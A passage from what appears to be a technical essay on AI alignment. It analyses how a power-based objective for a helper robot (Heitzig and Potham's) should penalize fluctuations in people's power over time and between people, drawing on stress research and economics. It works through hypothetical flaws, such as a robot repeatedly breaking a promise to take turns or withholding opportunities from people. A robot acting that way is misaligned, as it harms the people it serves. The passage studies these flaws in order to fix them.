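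*Psychosocial and Endocrine Antecedents of Responses to Social-Evaluative Stress* (Knight, 2017), a dissertation that reprints the experiment, gives the sizes of these effects. The interaction between status and stability accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in how far cortisol rose (p = 0.03). Among high-status people alone, the hierarchy's stability accounted for about 14 percent. The low-status builders' cortisol responses were almost identical in the two hierarchies (p = 0.94), so by this measure the possibility of promotion neither calmed them nor made them more anxious. The evidence that instability helps people at the bottom comes from heart measurements.

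Scheepers and Knight's (2019) review of this research, *Neuroendocrine and cardiovascular responses to shifting status*, describes a consistent pattern across several experiments, in which stable differences in status are stressful for people at the bottom and unstable ones for people at the top. They also list large gaps in the research. Nobody had yet measured hormonal or cardiovascular responses to an unstable hierarchy in an actual workplace or community, or studied how long such instability usually lasts. They suspect that it tends to resolve, whereas low rank in a stable hierarchy can last for years. A short-lived rise in a manager's cortisol may therefore matter less for health than a builder's lasting low rank, even if the manager's response is larger in the laboratory.

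The effects on behaviour are less settled. Jordan, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2011), in *Something to lose and nothing to gain*, report four studies in which people with unstable high power and people with stable low power took more risks than the other two groups. Scheepers and colleagues, however, cite earlier work in which powerful people became more cautious once their position was insecure. It is also unclear whether stress leads to risk-taking or results from it. Jordan and colleagues attribute the risk-taking partly to stress. *Rank, Stress, and Risk* (2024) conjectures that people who lose rank take risks to win it back, and that this causes the stress.

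The experimenters took their measurements before anyone's role had changed, so the results show only how people respond to the prospect of change. That prospect also lowered the average power a chief designer could expect and raised the average an assistant could expect. Suppose a chief has 3 bits of power, an assistant has 1, and "might change" means an even chance of swapping roles after the first of two rounds. A chief then expects an average of 2.5 bits instead of 3, and an assistant expects 1.5 instead of 1. An objective that merely added up expected bits would rank a chief whose role might change below one whose role was fixed, and would do the reverse for assistants, which matches the cardiovascular results. Adding a penalty on fluctuation would not change this order, because any function in which more power is better ranks 1 bit followed by 3 above 1 followed by 1. These experiments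 therefore cannot distinguish an objective that has such a penalty from one that does not. A better test would compare partners who share the decisions in both rounds with partners who take turns as chief on a schedule they know from the start.

### A sense of control that comes and goes

Psychologists who follow people over time have separated fluctuation from the average more directly, although they measure how much control people *feel* they have. People's sense of control varies systematically from day to day, so the variation is not just noise in their answers. Eizenman, Nesselroade, Featherman and Rowe found in 1997 that the stability of a person's beliefs about control predicted mortality better than the amount of control the person reported.

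Unstable feelings of control are correlated with earlier death, but researchers who discuss the finding allow that the fluctuation may be a warning sign rather than a cause. Somebody whose health is beginning to fail may feel capable one day and helpless the next. If the instability itself shortened lives, that would be the best evidence for a penalty on fluctuation.

A larger study looked at slower change. *Level and change in perceived control predict 19-year mortality*, by Infurna, Ram and Gerstorf, used interviews that tracked the sense of control of 2,840 Americans, aged 56 on average, over 16 years. Both the average level and the rate of change predicted mortality. But a rate of change measures a trend. Someone whose sense of control declines steadily has a strong trend and hardly any fluctuation, unlike Omar, who has a great deal of fluctuation and no trend.

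Both results also concern beliefs about control, and Herington's distinction between belief and fact applies to them too.

### Planning and security in light of the evidence

If the planning argument is right, people should pay for regular hours and early notice. On average, though, Mas and Pallais's applicants did not pay extra for hours that stayed the same each week. The researchers got similar results in a pilot that promised two weeks' notice instead of one. The most likely explanation is that a week's notice is enough for most of the plans people make around a job. These results don't extend to on-call shifts and same-day cancellations, which feature in the surveys that link schedules to poor sleep. Workers with those schedules lack notice, which already counts toward the measure of power, as the example of the two workshops showed.

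The security argument gets more support. Chief designers and managers showed signs of stress at the mere possibility of losing their position, which is the worry Wolff and de-Shalit had in mind. But that worry is about loss. The same uncertainty did not trouble the builders, and it seems to have helped the assistants somewhat. η cannot reflect this difference. A designer responding to these experiments would do better to look at the chance that a person drops below their current power.

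Even that has a drawback. The easiest way for a system to spare the chief designer the threat of losing the role is to make the roles permanent, and in the Leiden experiment the assistants who disengaged were the ones with permanent roles.

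## Choosing the form of the penalty

A designer who decides to give steadiness some weight needs a formula for it. The studies of schedules and rank suggest several things it might penalize, such as very bad periods, frequent change, or the loss of power that someone already has. A formula that penalizes one of these can miss the others. Heitzig and Potham derive theirs from eight conditions on how an objective should combine power over time, so a designer can see which condition they would have to drop to get a different penalty.

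The conditions concern P, the aggregate human power in a period. For one person with ξ = 1, P is that person's power in bits. T is the value of an entire trajectory of P from now on.

### From eight conditions to three formulas

| Condition | What it requires | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| T1, momentism | T depends only on the sequence of power levels | With T2 and T3, each period gets its own score, and T depends on the sum of the scores |
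| T2 | More power in any period raises T, and tiny changes in power have tiny effects | See T1 |
| T3, independence | If two courses have the same power in some period, the level they share there doesn't affect which ranks higher | See T1 |
| T4, disempowerment focus | Adding a last period in which everyone has unlimited power changes nothing | The same scores work for courses of any length |
| T5, prefix independence | Putting the same opening period before two courses doesn't change which ranks higher | Each period's score is a fixed multiple, γ_r, of the one before |
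| T6, impatience | If the second period has more power than the first, swapping them raises T | γ_r is below 1 |
| T7, delay invariance | Lowering power by the same number of bits in every period doesn't change which of two courses ranks higher | The score is either a straight line or an exponential function |
| T8, additivity | For one person and a single period, the values of two unrelated situations add up | A logarithm goes around the sum of exponential scores |

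The proof uses theorems from economics and measurement theory. Gérard Debreu showed that a ranking that satisfies T1 to T3 is equivalent to scoring each period separately and adding the scores. A result by Tjalling Koopmans then uses T5 to relate successive periods through the discount factor γ_r. At this point the objective ranks courses by a discounted sum of some increasing function of P, which could still be the square root.

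T7 excludes the square root. Suppose Omar alternates between 11 bits and 13, and the alternative is a steady 11.9. Under the square root his course has a steady equivalent of 11.98, so it ranks higher. Now take 10 bits away from every period of both courses. Omar alternates between 1 and 3, which the square root ranks equal to a steady 1.87, and the alternative, now a steady 1.9, ranks higher. The same subtraction on both sides has reversed the ranking. Only straight lines and exponential functions never do this, which leaves three formulas:

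T = discounted sum of P

T = log₂ (discounted sum of 2^(|η|P))

T = −log₂ (discounted sum of 2^(−ηP)), with η above 0

Unevenness doesn't affect the plain sum, but the formula with |η| rewards it and the one with two minus signs penalizes it. Heitzig and Potham choose the last because they want the robot to even out power over time. The penalty comes from the inner term, −2^(−ηP), which is concave, rising with P but levelling off towards zero. The logarithm around the sum doesn't affect which of two certain courses ranks higher, but it matters when the robot is unsure which course will occur.

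Only a function that levels off satisfies T4, the condition that seemed to force the choice, so the proposition should either list one formula or drop T4. Dropping T4 would let a designer choose among all three formulas, but the proof would then no longer connect the scores of courses that differ in length.

T4 also has the awkward consequence that adding a period of ordinary power lowers T, since adding a period of unlimited power leaves it unchanged. With η at 1 and no discounting, two periods at 2 bits give a T of 1, and three give 0.42. The formula in effect adds up shortfalls from unlimited power, and a longer course has more of them. The robot's actions can therefore gain an advantage unrelated to anyone's power if they end the modelled course sooner. The steady equivalent avoids this problem, but only because it compares courses of the same length.

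It also matters that T8 requires additivity only within a single period. Heitzig and Potham remark that they could not require it over several periods and still penalize unevenness. Suppose Omar's power at work goes 1, 3, 1, 3 while his power at home goes 3, 1, 3, 1. With η at 1, each part alone has a steady equivalent of 1.68 bits, and these add up to 3.36, but his total power is a steady 4. If both parts rise and fall in step, his total alternates between 2 and 6, and the steady equivalent is 2.91. A system that models only Omar's job would therefore penalize fluctuations that his home life evens out.

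### What η costs in bits

Without discounting, the steady equivalent of a course is

−(1/η) × log₂ (average of 2^(−ηP)).

When η is 1, periods of 1 bit and 3 bits contribute ½ and ⅛. These average 0.3125, which gives a steady equivalent of 1.68 bits. The penalty grows disproportionately as the swing widens. Periods of 0 and 4 bits have the same average power of 2 bits, but their steady equivalent is 0.91 bits.

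If the fluctuations are small, the penalty in bits is about (η × ln 2 / 2) times the variance of power, where the variance is the average squared distance from the mean and ln 2 is about 0.69. This approximation comes from expanding the exponential around the average level of power. Deviations above and below the average cancel in the first-order term, so the leading remaining term depends on the squared deviations.

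| Power in alternate periods | η | Steady equivalent | Cost in bits | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 2.5 | 1 | 1.92 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 1.68 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 1.46 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| 0 and 4 | 1 | 0.91 | 1.09 | 1.39 |

The approximation is good while the swings are small compared with 1/η bits, but too high for larger regular swings like these. It also doesn't distinguish rare collapses from rare windfalls. The courses 4, 4, 4, 0 and 2, 2, 2, 6 both average 3 bits with a variance of 3, so the approximate cost is 1.04 for each. The exact cost is 1.25 for the course with the collapse and 0.61 for the one with the windfall. Anyone who cares about people's worst periods therefore has a reason to prefer the exact formula.

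Work on inequality between people offers another way to interpret η. Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2024) ask how large a sacrifice one individual can be asked to bear so that another can receive a large gain, and show that the answer indicates how averse to inequality the evaluator is. The same question can be asked about two periods in one person's life. If power starts out equal in both and there is no discounting, then under Heitzig and Potham's formula a gain in one period, however large, can justify a loss of at most 1/η bits in the other. This limit is 1 bit when η is 1, half a bit when η is 2, and 10 bits when η is 0.1.

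Neither the limit nor the penalty for a given swing depends on the starting level. The penalty for moving between 11 and 13 bits is 0.32 bits, the same as for moving between 1 and 3. This follows from T7, and it is debatable, because the strongest reason for penalizing unevenness was that people's worst periods deserve priority, and a person who never has fewer than 11 bits has no very bad periods.

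Heitzig and Potham offer two motivations for T7. The 2026 paper considers delay. If every goal takes one period longer to reach, every C shrinks by the same factor, and that alone should not change which course is better. Their 2025 motivation was uncertainty left out of the model, which multiplies every probability of success by the same factor. Both motivations are reasonable. But Heitzig and Potham also require every state to satisfy some possible goal, and no delay can reduce the C of a goal that is already satisfied, so a uniform reduction can't strictly happen in their framework. T7 looks more like a simplifying assumption than a principle, and someone with a reason to treat low power differently from high power could reasonably drop it.

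The 2025 paper uses the same penalty with a different neutral point, which can mislead anyone comparing values of η. With one person and ξ at 1, the robot's reward for a period is minus one over the number of options, and η is an exponent on that fraction. This equals −2^(−ηP). Heitzig and Potham required η to exceed 1 because they were measuring unevenness in the fractions. In bits, an η of 1 is already far from neutral, as the 0.32 shows. Their gridworld experiment used 1.1, which is close to neutral for the fractions but gives a course of 1 and 3 bits a steady equivalent of 1.65 bits.

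### Order and frequency

Apart from discounting, the formula ignores the order of periods, so it penalizes unevenness regardless of how often power changes. With η at 1, a person whose power goes 1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3 and a person whose power goes 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3 both have a steady equivalent of 1.68 bits, though the first person's power changes five times and the second's rises only once. The formula also ranks a flat 2, 2, 2 above a rising 1, 2, 3, whose steady equivalent is 1.78 bits.

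The objective's insensitivity to fluctuation comes from T3 and T5, which together require each period to contribute its own score, calculated with the same function every time apart from γ_r. T1 restricts the objective to the sequence of power levels, but that sequence is ordered, so an objective that satisfies T1 could still count every change in it.

In *Expectation and Variation in Multi-Period Decisions*, Gilboa (1989) criticized this step in economics well before anyone applied it to power. He imagined a person with a high payoff (H) or a low one (L) in each of four periods, who gives every period equal weight but is worse off each time the level changes. The harm might be the strain of a change in social status or, for a firm, the need to reorganize production. Such a person would be indifferent between HHLL and LLHH and would prefer either to HLHL or LHLH, which are equally bad. No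 set of scores for individual periods can produce this ranking when added up. Applying a concave function to the payoffs doesn't help, because with only two levels it can only change the gap between them.

HHLL ranks above LHLH, and both courses have H in the second period and L in the third. Changing those shared periods to L and then H gives HLHL and LLHH, and the ranking reverses. This violates T3, under which changing what two courses share cannot affect their ranking. Gilboa therefore weakened the condition. Changing a shared stretch must preserve the ranking only if the two courses also agree in the periods just before and just after it, so that the change adds the same amount of variation to both.

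From this and some technical conditions, Gilboa derived a formula that adds up each period's weighted score and a term proportional to its distance from the previous period's score. If that term's coefficient is negative, the formula penalizes change. The penalty rate has a limit. For every period except the first and last, the weight must be at least the sum of the penalty rates for the changes into and out of that period. If every weight is 1 and the penalty rate is constant, the rate can be at most half a bit per bit of change. At a rate of 0.75, scores of 1, 2, 1 would total 2.5 and scores of 1, 1, 1 would total 3, so giving a person an extra bit for one period would count as harm.

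Gilboa anticipated the objection that adjustment costs belong in the payoffs, and replied that including them there could hide the special structure of the preferences. The objection is stronger for an objective built from power than in his examples, because C already falls when interruptions stop people from finishing things, as in Nadia's workshop. A separate penalty on change is then justified only if change causes some harm that the list of goals misses. Declining health, which is associated with volatile working hours among men, may be such a harm.

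### Four alternatives compared

Besides using Heitzig and Potham's formula, a designer could subtract a multiple of the variance, penalize every change, penalize only falls, or set a floor. The table gives the steady equivalent of five courses that all average 2 bits. The variance penalty subtracts 0.35 times the variance from the average, which matches the approximation at η = 1. The other two penalties are 0.25 bits per bit of change and 0.5 bits per bit of fall, spread evenly over the six periods.

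| Course | η = 1 | Variance | Every change | Falls only | Floor at 1.5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Allowed |
| 1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3 | 1.68 | 1.65 | 1.58 | 1.67 | Ruled out |
| 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3 | 1.68 | 1.65 | 1.92 | 2 | Ruled out |
| 3, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1 | 1.68 | 1.65 | 1.92 | 1.83 | Ruled out |
| 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 1.78 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 2 | Ruled out |

**Variance around the mean.** The advantage of this penalty is its simplicity. Most people who will have to approve or audit an objective know what variance is, anyone can compute it from a record of power levels, and reinforcement learning researchers have worked on penalizing it. Like η, it ignores order. For small swings the two give nearly the same answers, so the choice between them hardly matters, but where they disagree, variance is wrong. It violates T2, because a large enough peak raises the penalty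 by more than it raises the average. With the coefficient of 0.35, alternating between 1 bit and 7 scores 0.85, which is worse than having 1 bit in every period. Heitzig and Potham's formula gives the same course a steady equivalent of 1.98.

**A charge on each change.** This form penalizes frequent change, since every rise and every fall adds to the penalty. It gives different values to the two courses that η treats alike, 1.58 for the alternating course and 1.92 for the course with one change. It is the natural choice for a designer who thinks that adapting to change wears people down. Gilboa's formula works with any score per period, so a designer can combine this form with η by using −2^(−ηP) as the score and charging for changes in that score. With η at 1 and a coefficient of 0.25, the steady equivalents are then 1.36 for the alternating course and 1.61 for the course with one change.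 The combination still satisfies T7, since lowering every period by the same number of bits multiplies the scores and their differences by the same factor.

The main drawback is that penalizing every change also penalizes gains. A student who gains a bit of power after an exam is penalized as much as one who loses the same amount. The system must also track the previous period's power, and the result depends on the length of the period. If power dips and recovers within a month, a monthly penalty misses the dip, while a daily penalty counts it twice, once on the way down and once on the way up.

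**A penalty on falls only.** Shalev's *Loss Aversion in a Multi-Period Model* adapts Gilboa's idea so that the direction of a change counts as well as its size. The model draws on loss aversion, the finding in Tversky and Kahneman's prospect theory that people weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. Applied to power, it would not penalize the gains children and students make as they develop. It also fits the laboratory experiments on rank, where stress came with the threat of loss.

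For someone like Omar, whose power goes up and down indefinitely, penalizing only falls is almost the same as penalizing all change. His power must rise after each fall before it can fall again, so over a long run falls make up about half of all the change. A penalty of 0.5 on falls then adds up to about the same total as a penalty of 0.25 on all change. The two totals differ only by an amount proportional to the gap between his starting and final power. A designer who penalizes falls is therefore combining a penalty on change with a preference for courses that end higher than they began, and should be willing to defend both.

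The penalty also depends on what counts as a fall. Shalev compares each period with the one before. Models of habit compare it with what a person has grown used to, and *Asset Pricing for the Shortfall Averse*, a model of investors in financial markets, compares it with the highest level of consumption a person has ever reached. Investors in that model are reluctant to raise their own peak, because a higher peak lowers the value of everything they consume later. A system that judged people's power this way might withhold opportunities from them. Suppose the penalty in each period is 0.5 bits for every bit below a person's past peak. Someone has a steady 2 bits of power, and the system could raise it to 3 for one period. This would add 1 bit but bring a penalty of 0.5 bits in every later period, so the system would do better to withhold the increase if more than two periods follow. If the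 penalty were based on the previous period instead, the system would lose 0.5 bits only once and would provide the increase.

*A Model of Utility Smoothing* (Wakai, 2008) builds the asymmetry into the discount factor. The model compares the current period with the average of the future. If the future is better, the difference is a gain, which the model discounts more heavily than a loss. For example, the future might get a weight of 0.4 when it is better than the present and 0.6 when it is worse. Then 1 bit followed by 3 scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8, and 3 followed by 1 scores 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8, while a steady 2 scores 2. The model remains dynamically consistent, meaning that a plan that looks best today still looks best when the time comes to carry it out. The model conflicts with T6 because, if the bad periods are all in the future, moving one of them to today can be an improvement.

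If the concern is a person's worst periods, the direct approach is to set a floor below which their power may not fall. A floor doesn't discourage growth or ordinary ups and downs above that level, and people can check whether a system has kept to it without learning any mathematics.

Neither η nor Heitzig and Potham's proposed constraint prevents a person's power from dropping to zero for a period. Suppose a person has half a bit of power in each of two periods. With η at 1, taking it away entirely in one period is worthwhile if power in the other rises to about 1.3 bits. The constraint compares an action with keeping power at its present level forever, so later gains can make up for a temporary drop. With power now at 2 bits, η at 1 and γ_r at 0.9, the robot may let power drop to 1 bit in the next period if it then settles at 2.17 bits or more, or to 0 if it then settles at 2.58 bits.

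Heitzig and Potham warn that requiring their long-run measure never to fall could make the problem infeasible, and a strict floor in every period is more likely to do so. If a storm will take someone below 1.5 bits whatever the robot does, the floor rules out every action and provides no way to choose the least bad one.

A penalty on the shortfall solves this. The objective adds up bits and subtracts an extra bit for each bit a period falls below the floor. Alternating between 1 and 3 bits is then penalized, because the low periods are half a bit short, while alternating between 11 and 13 is not. The formula deliberately violates T7, because it is meant to treat low levels differently from high ones. But it discourages fluctuation only for people whose power crosses the floor. For someone who is always below it, every bit counts double, so swinging between 0.5 and 1 bit scores the same as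 a steady 0.75. To protect the people with the least power from fluctuation as well, a designer would need a curve that stays curved even at the lowest levels of power, as Heitzig and Potham's does.

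## Whose fluctuation is counted: individuals or the population

The formula that penalizes unevenness over time applies to P, the aggregate power of everyone in a period. With more than one person, a designer must choose whether to combine people within each period and then combine the periods, or to combine each person's periods and then combine the people. Heitzig and Potham combine people first, so their η acts on fluctuations in the population's power. How much one person's fluctuations matter depends mostly on ξ, the parameter for inequality between people.

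### Combining people within a period

For a given period, with I standing for each person's power in bits,

P = −log₂ (sum over all people of 2^(−ξI)).

When ξ is 1, each person adds a shortfall to the sum, equal to one divided by their number of options. If Sam has 1 bit and Tess has 2, their shortfalls are ½ and ¼, the sum is ¾, and P is 0.42 bits.

The shortfall shrinks quickly as power grows, so P mostly follows the people with the least power, and a penalty on fluctuation in P is close to a penalty on fluctuation in their power. If Sam stays at 1 bit while Tess swings between 5 and 9 bits, P moves only between 0.91 and 0.99. If Tess stays at 5 bits while Sam swings between 1 and 3, P moves between 0.91 and 2.68.

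Heitzig and Potham want strong protection for such people, and they prove that reducing someone from 1 bit to 0 cannot be made up for by raising k other people from 1 bit to any level, as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. That limit is one person when ξ is 1 and three when ξ is 2. Above the limit, gains to others can outweigh the loss. When ξ is 1, for example, raising two others from 1 bit to a little over 2 bits each is enough to justify taking away a third person's last choice.

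P also depends on how many people there are. If everyone has the same power, doubling the population lowers P by exactly 1 bit, whatever ξ is. P would fluctuate in a resort town that fills up every summer, even if nobody's power changed. Heitzig and Potham avoid this by modelling a fixed set of people, and expect problems of population ethics when the approach covers very large groups.

### Taking turns

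Suppose there are two possible arrangements over two periods. In one, Sam has 1 bit in both periods and Tess has 2 in both. In the other, Sam has 1 bit and then 2, while Tess has 2 and then 1. Under either arrangement, every period has one person with 1 bit and one with 2. P is therefore the same in every period, so the two arrangements get the same score for every ξ, η and discount factor.

Two of the conditions behind the formula produce this tie. Anonymity makes P depend only on how many people have each level of power, and momentism makes the score depend only on the sequence of P. Together they mean that swapping people's levels of power within any period doesn't change the score. If a town must cut electricity to a tenth of its homes each day, and every household would lose the same number of bits from a cut, the objective gives the same score to rotating the cuts as to cutting off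 the same tenth permanently.

Measured power would usually soften this result, because a person who will get a turn tomorrow already has some of the power it will bring. Suppose Sam and Tess share a workshop with a good bench, where four one-day projects are possible, and a poor bench, where only two of them are. With γ_h at 0.9 and ζ at 2, someone who always has the poor bench has 0.70 bits, and someone who always has the good one has 1.70. If they swap every day, the person at the poor bench has 1.55 bits, since the other two projects only have to wait a day. With ξ at 1, P is 0.62 if they swap and 0.11 if they don't, so the objective favours swapping here. It no longer does when goals have fixed dates, or when turns last so long that γ_h removes the value of waiting.

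### Fluctuating alone and fluctuating together

People-first aggregation still penalizes some individual fluctuation. With ξ at 1, Omar loses 0.32 bits to his swings, but that loss comes from the curve that ξ sets. If he is one person among many, his swings barely change the total, so η adds almost no penalty for them.

The table gives steady equivalents for ξ = 1 and no discounting. In the first row, only Omar alternates between 1 and 3 bits, while 1,000 other people stay at 2. In the second, everyone alternates in step with him.

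| Who fluctuates | η = 0.1 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar, among 1,000 people with steady power | 1.68 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| Everyone, in step | 1.97 | 1.68 | 1.46 |

If someone lowered η to 0.1 because they believed that good days make up for bad ones, the penalty on Omar would not change. To reduce it, they would have to lower ξ, which also weakens the protection of Sam against Tess. This is a problem because the most defensible position on steadiness was strong aversion to inequality between people and little or none to inequality between one person's days. People-first aggregation cannot express that position in a large population.

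η controls fluctuation that people share. Heitzig and Potham (2025) give an example with two people over two periods. In one course, the first person has 1 bit of power and then 2, while the second has 2 bits and then 1. In the other, both have 1 bit and then 2. Heitzig and Potham wanted the robot to prefer the first course because the two people's combined power is spread more evenly over time, although each person's own power is just as uneven in both.

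Whether the robot has this preference depends on η. With ξ at 1, the shortfalls add up to ¾ in each period of the staggered course, and to 1 and then ½ when everyone rises together. The robot's reward for a period is minus this sum raised to the power η, so at η = 1 both courses total −1.5. At 1.1, the value in the gridworld experiment, the robot slightly prefers the staggered course, which totals −1.457 against −1.467. Below 1, it prefers everyone to rise together, because the inequality within each period lowers the reward more than the shared dip does. Changing ξ doesn't move this threshold, but discounting does. With γ_r at 0.9, rising together is worse because the bad period comes first, and the robot prefers the staggered course from an η of about 0.7.

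The 2025 paper requires η to exceed 1, so its example always holds, leaving aside the order of periods. The 2026 paper only requires η to exceed 0. If a designer sets η to 0.5 and there is no discounting, the objective reverses the earlier paper's ranking in that example.

### Combining each person's periods first

In an appendix to the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham set out the opposite order. They first compute a long-run value for each person from that person's own course, using η and a discount factor that could reflect the person's life expectancy. Then they combine these values over people, using ξ. With certainty and no discounting, and with ρ left at 1, the two steps are

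L (one person) = −log₂ (sum over periods of 2^(−ηI)),

L′ (everyone) = −log₂ (sum over people of 2^(−ξL)).

With η at 1, the first step adds up a person's shortfalls. If the inequality is permanent, Sam's shortfalls add up to ½ + ½ = 1 and Tess's to ¼ + ¼ = ½. If they take turns, each person's add up to ½ + ¼ = ¾. The second step raises each person's sum to the power ξ, adds the results and takes the negative logarithm of the total, so a smaller total gives a higher score.

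| ξ | Permanent inequality | Taking turns | Which scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −log₂ (1 + 0.25) = −0.32 | −log₂ (0.5625 + 0.5625) = −0.17 | Taking turns |
| 1 | −log₂ (1 + 0.5) = −0.58 | −log₂ (0.75 + 0.75) = −0.58 | Neither |
| 0.5 | −log₂ (1 + 0.707) = −0.77 | −log₂ (0.866 + 0.866) = −0.79 | Permanent inequality |

Turn-taking makes the two lives equal, which counts in its favor, but makes each of them uneven, which counts against it. The two people's shortfalls add up to 1.5 either way. Raising each person's shortfall to the power ξ penalizes an unequal division of this total if ξ is above 1 and rewards it if ξ is below 1. The threshold is ξ = 1 whatever η is, because the same η applies to every shortfall before ξ is applied. In bits, the aversion to unevenness within a life is η and the aversion to inequality between steady lives is ξ × η, so the second exceeds the first exactly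 when ξ is above 1.

This gives the designer the setting that was missing before. With η at 0.1 and ξ at 20, the objective hardly penalizes Omar's alternation, which is equivalent to a steady 1.97 bits however many other people there are. Between people with steady lives, it is as averse to inequality as the people-first formula with ξ at 2. However, the parameter ρ in the appendix's formula also multiplies each person's long-run value, so setting it to 2 moves the threshold for turn-taking to ξ = ½, even though nobody in the example faces any risk.

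Time-first aggregation has a weakness too. It gives the same score to two people who take turns and two people who rise together, because each person has the same set of levels in both cases. The table compares four courses, with the first parameter in each order at 1 and the second at 2.

| Course | Sam | Tess | People first (ξ = 1, η = 2) | Time first (η = 1, ξ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent inequality | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | −0.17 | −0.32 |
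| Taking turns | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| Rising together | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | −0.32 | −0.17 |
| Equal and steady | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns mirror each other because swapping people with periods turns permanent inequality into rising together.

Philosophers have argued over the middle two rows. Cass (2023) discusses a case that Bidadanure and McKerlie used against the view that only complete lives matter. Two castes in a feudal society trade places every twenty years, so each dominates the other for the same length of time. Their complete lives are equal, yet the arrangement seems unjust. Time-first aggregation scores it the same as a society in which both castes have their good and bad periods at the same time. People-first aggregation is sensitive to the gap between the castes in each period, but with η above 1 it ranks the swapping castes higher, as in the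 2025 example. It ranks the society with shared good and bad periods higher only when η is below 1. The case isn't a clean test of either order of aggregation, because part of what seems wrong is that one caste controls the other, and a list of power levels doesn't record who controls whom.

### Income mobility

Economists met the same problem when they tried to say what is good about income mobility. In *On the Evaluation of Economic Mobility*, Gottschalk and Spolaore (2001) started from a society in which half the people have low consumption and half have high consumption in each of two periods. Between periods, everyone might keep their place, everyone might switch, or each person's second-period consumption might be unrelated to their first. If welfare is the sum of everyone's utility in every period, these three societies are equally good, as in the turn-taking case, because each period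 has the same mix of rich and poor.

An earlier framework by Atkinson and Bourguignon broke the tie by applying another curve to each person's total over both periods. In this framework, complete reversal, in which all the poor become rich and all the rich become poor, is valuable when aversion to inequality between lifetimes exceeds aversion to fluctuation within them. If consumption stands for the number of options, this condition is the same as ξ > 1 in the time-first formula.

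Gottschalk and Spolaore thought such a framework left something out, because the best society in it is always one of the extremes, and a society where the past doesn't determine the future has no special merit. So they added a third parameter, for aversion to the risk that remains about the second period once a person knows the first. They replace each person's uncertain second period with the certain amount that the person would accept instead. When the second period doesn't depend on the first, everyone faces the same prospects, which makes lives more equal and less uneven as seen from the first period, but also leaves people uncertain about the second. They prove that this unpredictability is worth having only if aversion to lifetime inequality and aversion to fluctuation are both at least as strong as aversion to future risk, and at least one is stronger.

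People-first aggregation does not account for any of this. Suppose a coin toss in each period decides which of Sam and Tess gets 1 bit and which gets 2. P is 0.42 however the coins land, so the objective does not penalize the fluctuation or the risk, and it scores the coin tosses the same as fixed roles or a rota.

Gottschalk and Spolaore used their measure to compare incomes in 1984 and 1993 among people in the United States and West Germany who were 25 to 55 years old in 1984. They computed the share of average income that each society would give up to remove all inequality between people and periods, and asked how much mobility reduced that share. They set aversion to lifetime inequality at 4 throughout. On their scale, this value and an aversion to fluctuation of 2 correspond to ξ = 3 and η = 1 in the time-first formula.

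| Aversion to fluctuation | Aversion to future risk | Reduction due to mobility, US | Reduction due to mobility, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.312 | 0.232 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.156 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.090 | 0.096 |

American mobility looks clearly more valuable if fluctuation isn't penalized, but the two countries come out level once it is. The parameters are assumptions, so the table doesn't show how averse to fluctuation anyone should be. It also uses two incomes nine years apart, so an ordinary career with steady raises registers as fluctuation, while a volatile decade that ends where it began does not. Still, the table shows how much the choice of penalty can matter, since a designer who gave fluctuation within a life no weight of its own would have concluded that one country gained much more from mobility than the other.

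### Keeping a promise to take turns

The time-first formula, as written in the appendix, has a serious problem because each person's long-run value adds up present and future periods but not past ones.

Suppose ξ is 2, η is 1, and the robot plans to give Sam 1 bit and Tess 2 bits in the first period, then swap them in the second. When the second period arrives, the robot finds it could instead leave Sam at 1 bit and give Tess 2.1. Judged from the start, breaking the plan this way scores −0.30, worse than the −0.17 for keeping it. But judged from the second period, breaking the plan scores 1.72 and keeping it scores 1.68, because Sam's bad first period no longer counts. The robot therefore breaks the plan, and with more periods it could keep postponing Sam's turn indefinitely.

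The remedy is to carry each person's accumulated shortfall forward, so that the robot still counts Sam's first period when it decides about the second. This makes the objective harder to compute, because the state of the world must include a running total for every person. The designer must also choose when the total starts. If it starts at birth, people who had little power early in life have a claim to more now, which the designer might or might not want. People-first aggregation avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on which person has how much power, so it needs no record of each person's past.

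### The case for people-first aggregation

Heitzig and Potham chose people-first aggregation mostly for four reasons, which they call pragmatic. It gives a figure for humanity's present power, which can be used to reason about the balance between generations or between humans and AI systems. It gives the robot a reward for each period, which suits reinforcement learning. A combination of P and its long-run value can constrain a robot that otherwise helps its user. Finally, applied economists tend to use this order when they compare generations, as in models of growth and climate policy, whereas philosophers of welfare more often start with whole lives.

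None of the four reasons implies that it makes no difference whether the same person is always worst off. The first reason supports computing P, which a system could do while pursuing a time-first objective. It may also support more than that, because if everyone is weak at the same moment, nobody can help anyone else or correct the system. This is probably the best argument for preferring the staggered course, and it concerns humanity as a whole, which makes P the right quantity to keep steady.

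The precedent from economics is weaker than it looks. When each period is a generation, no one lives through two periods, so no individual's fluctuation goes uncounted. An AI system that acts from day to day deals with the same people repeatedly, so the order of aggregation determines whether it has any reason to spread bad days among them.

The constraint gives individuals little protection. If Sam has 1 bit and Tess has 2, an action that permanently swapped their levels would leave P at 0.42, and the constraint would allow it even though Tess loses half her options. With the time-first formula, a designer could apply the constraint to each person separately, so that no one's long-run value may fall below what they would have by staying at their present level. Such a rule would often be impossible to satisfy, since many useful actions leave someone worse off. A designer could still report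 which people fall below that line, and by how much, alongside the aggregate.

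## Separating aversion to fluctuation from aversion to risk

Most of the courses compared so far were certain, but an AI system rarely knows which course a person's power will take, so its objective must also rank gambles. A designer may feel differently about gambles than about fluctuation. Omar's power alternates between 1 and 3 bits on a known schedule, so he only has to wait for his good periods. Priya's power is set at 1 bit or 3 forever by a single coin toss, so she may never have a good period. One designer might want to penalize Priya's gamble heavily and Omar's alternation hardly at all, and another might want the opposite, but the most obvious way to build an objective allows neither.

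### Why one curve sets both attitudes

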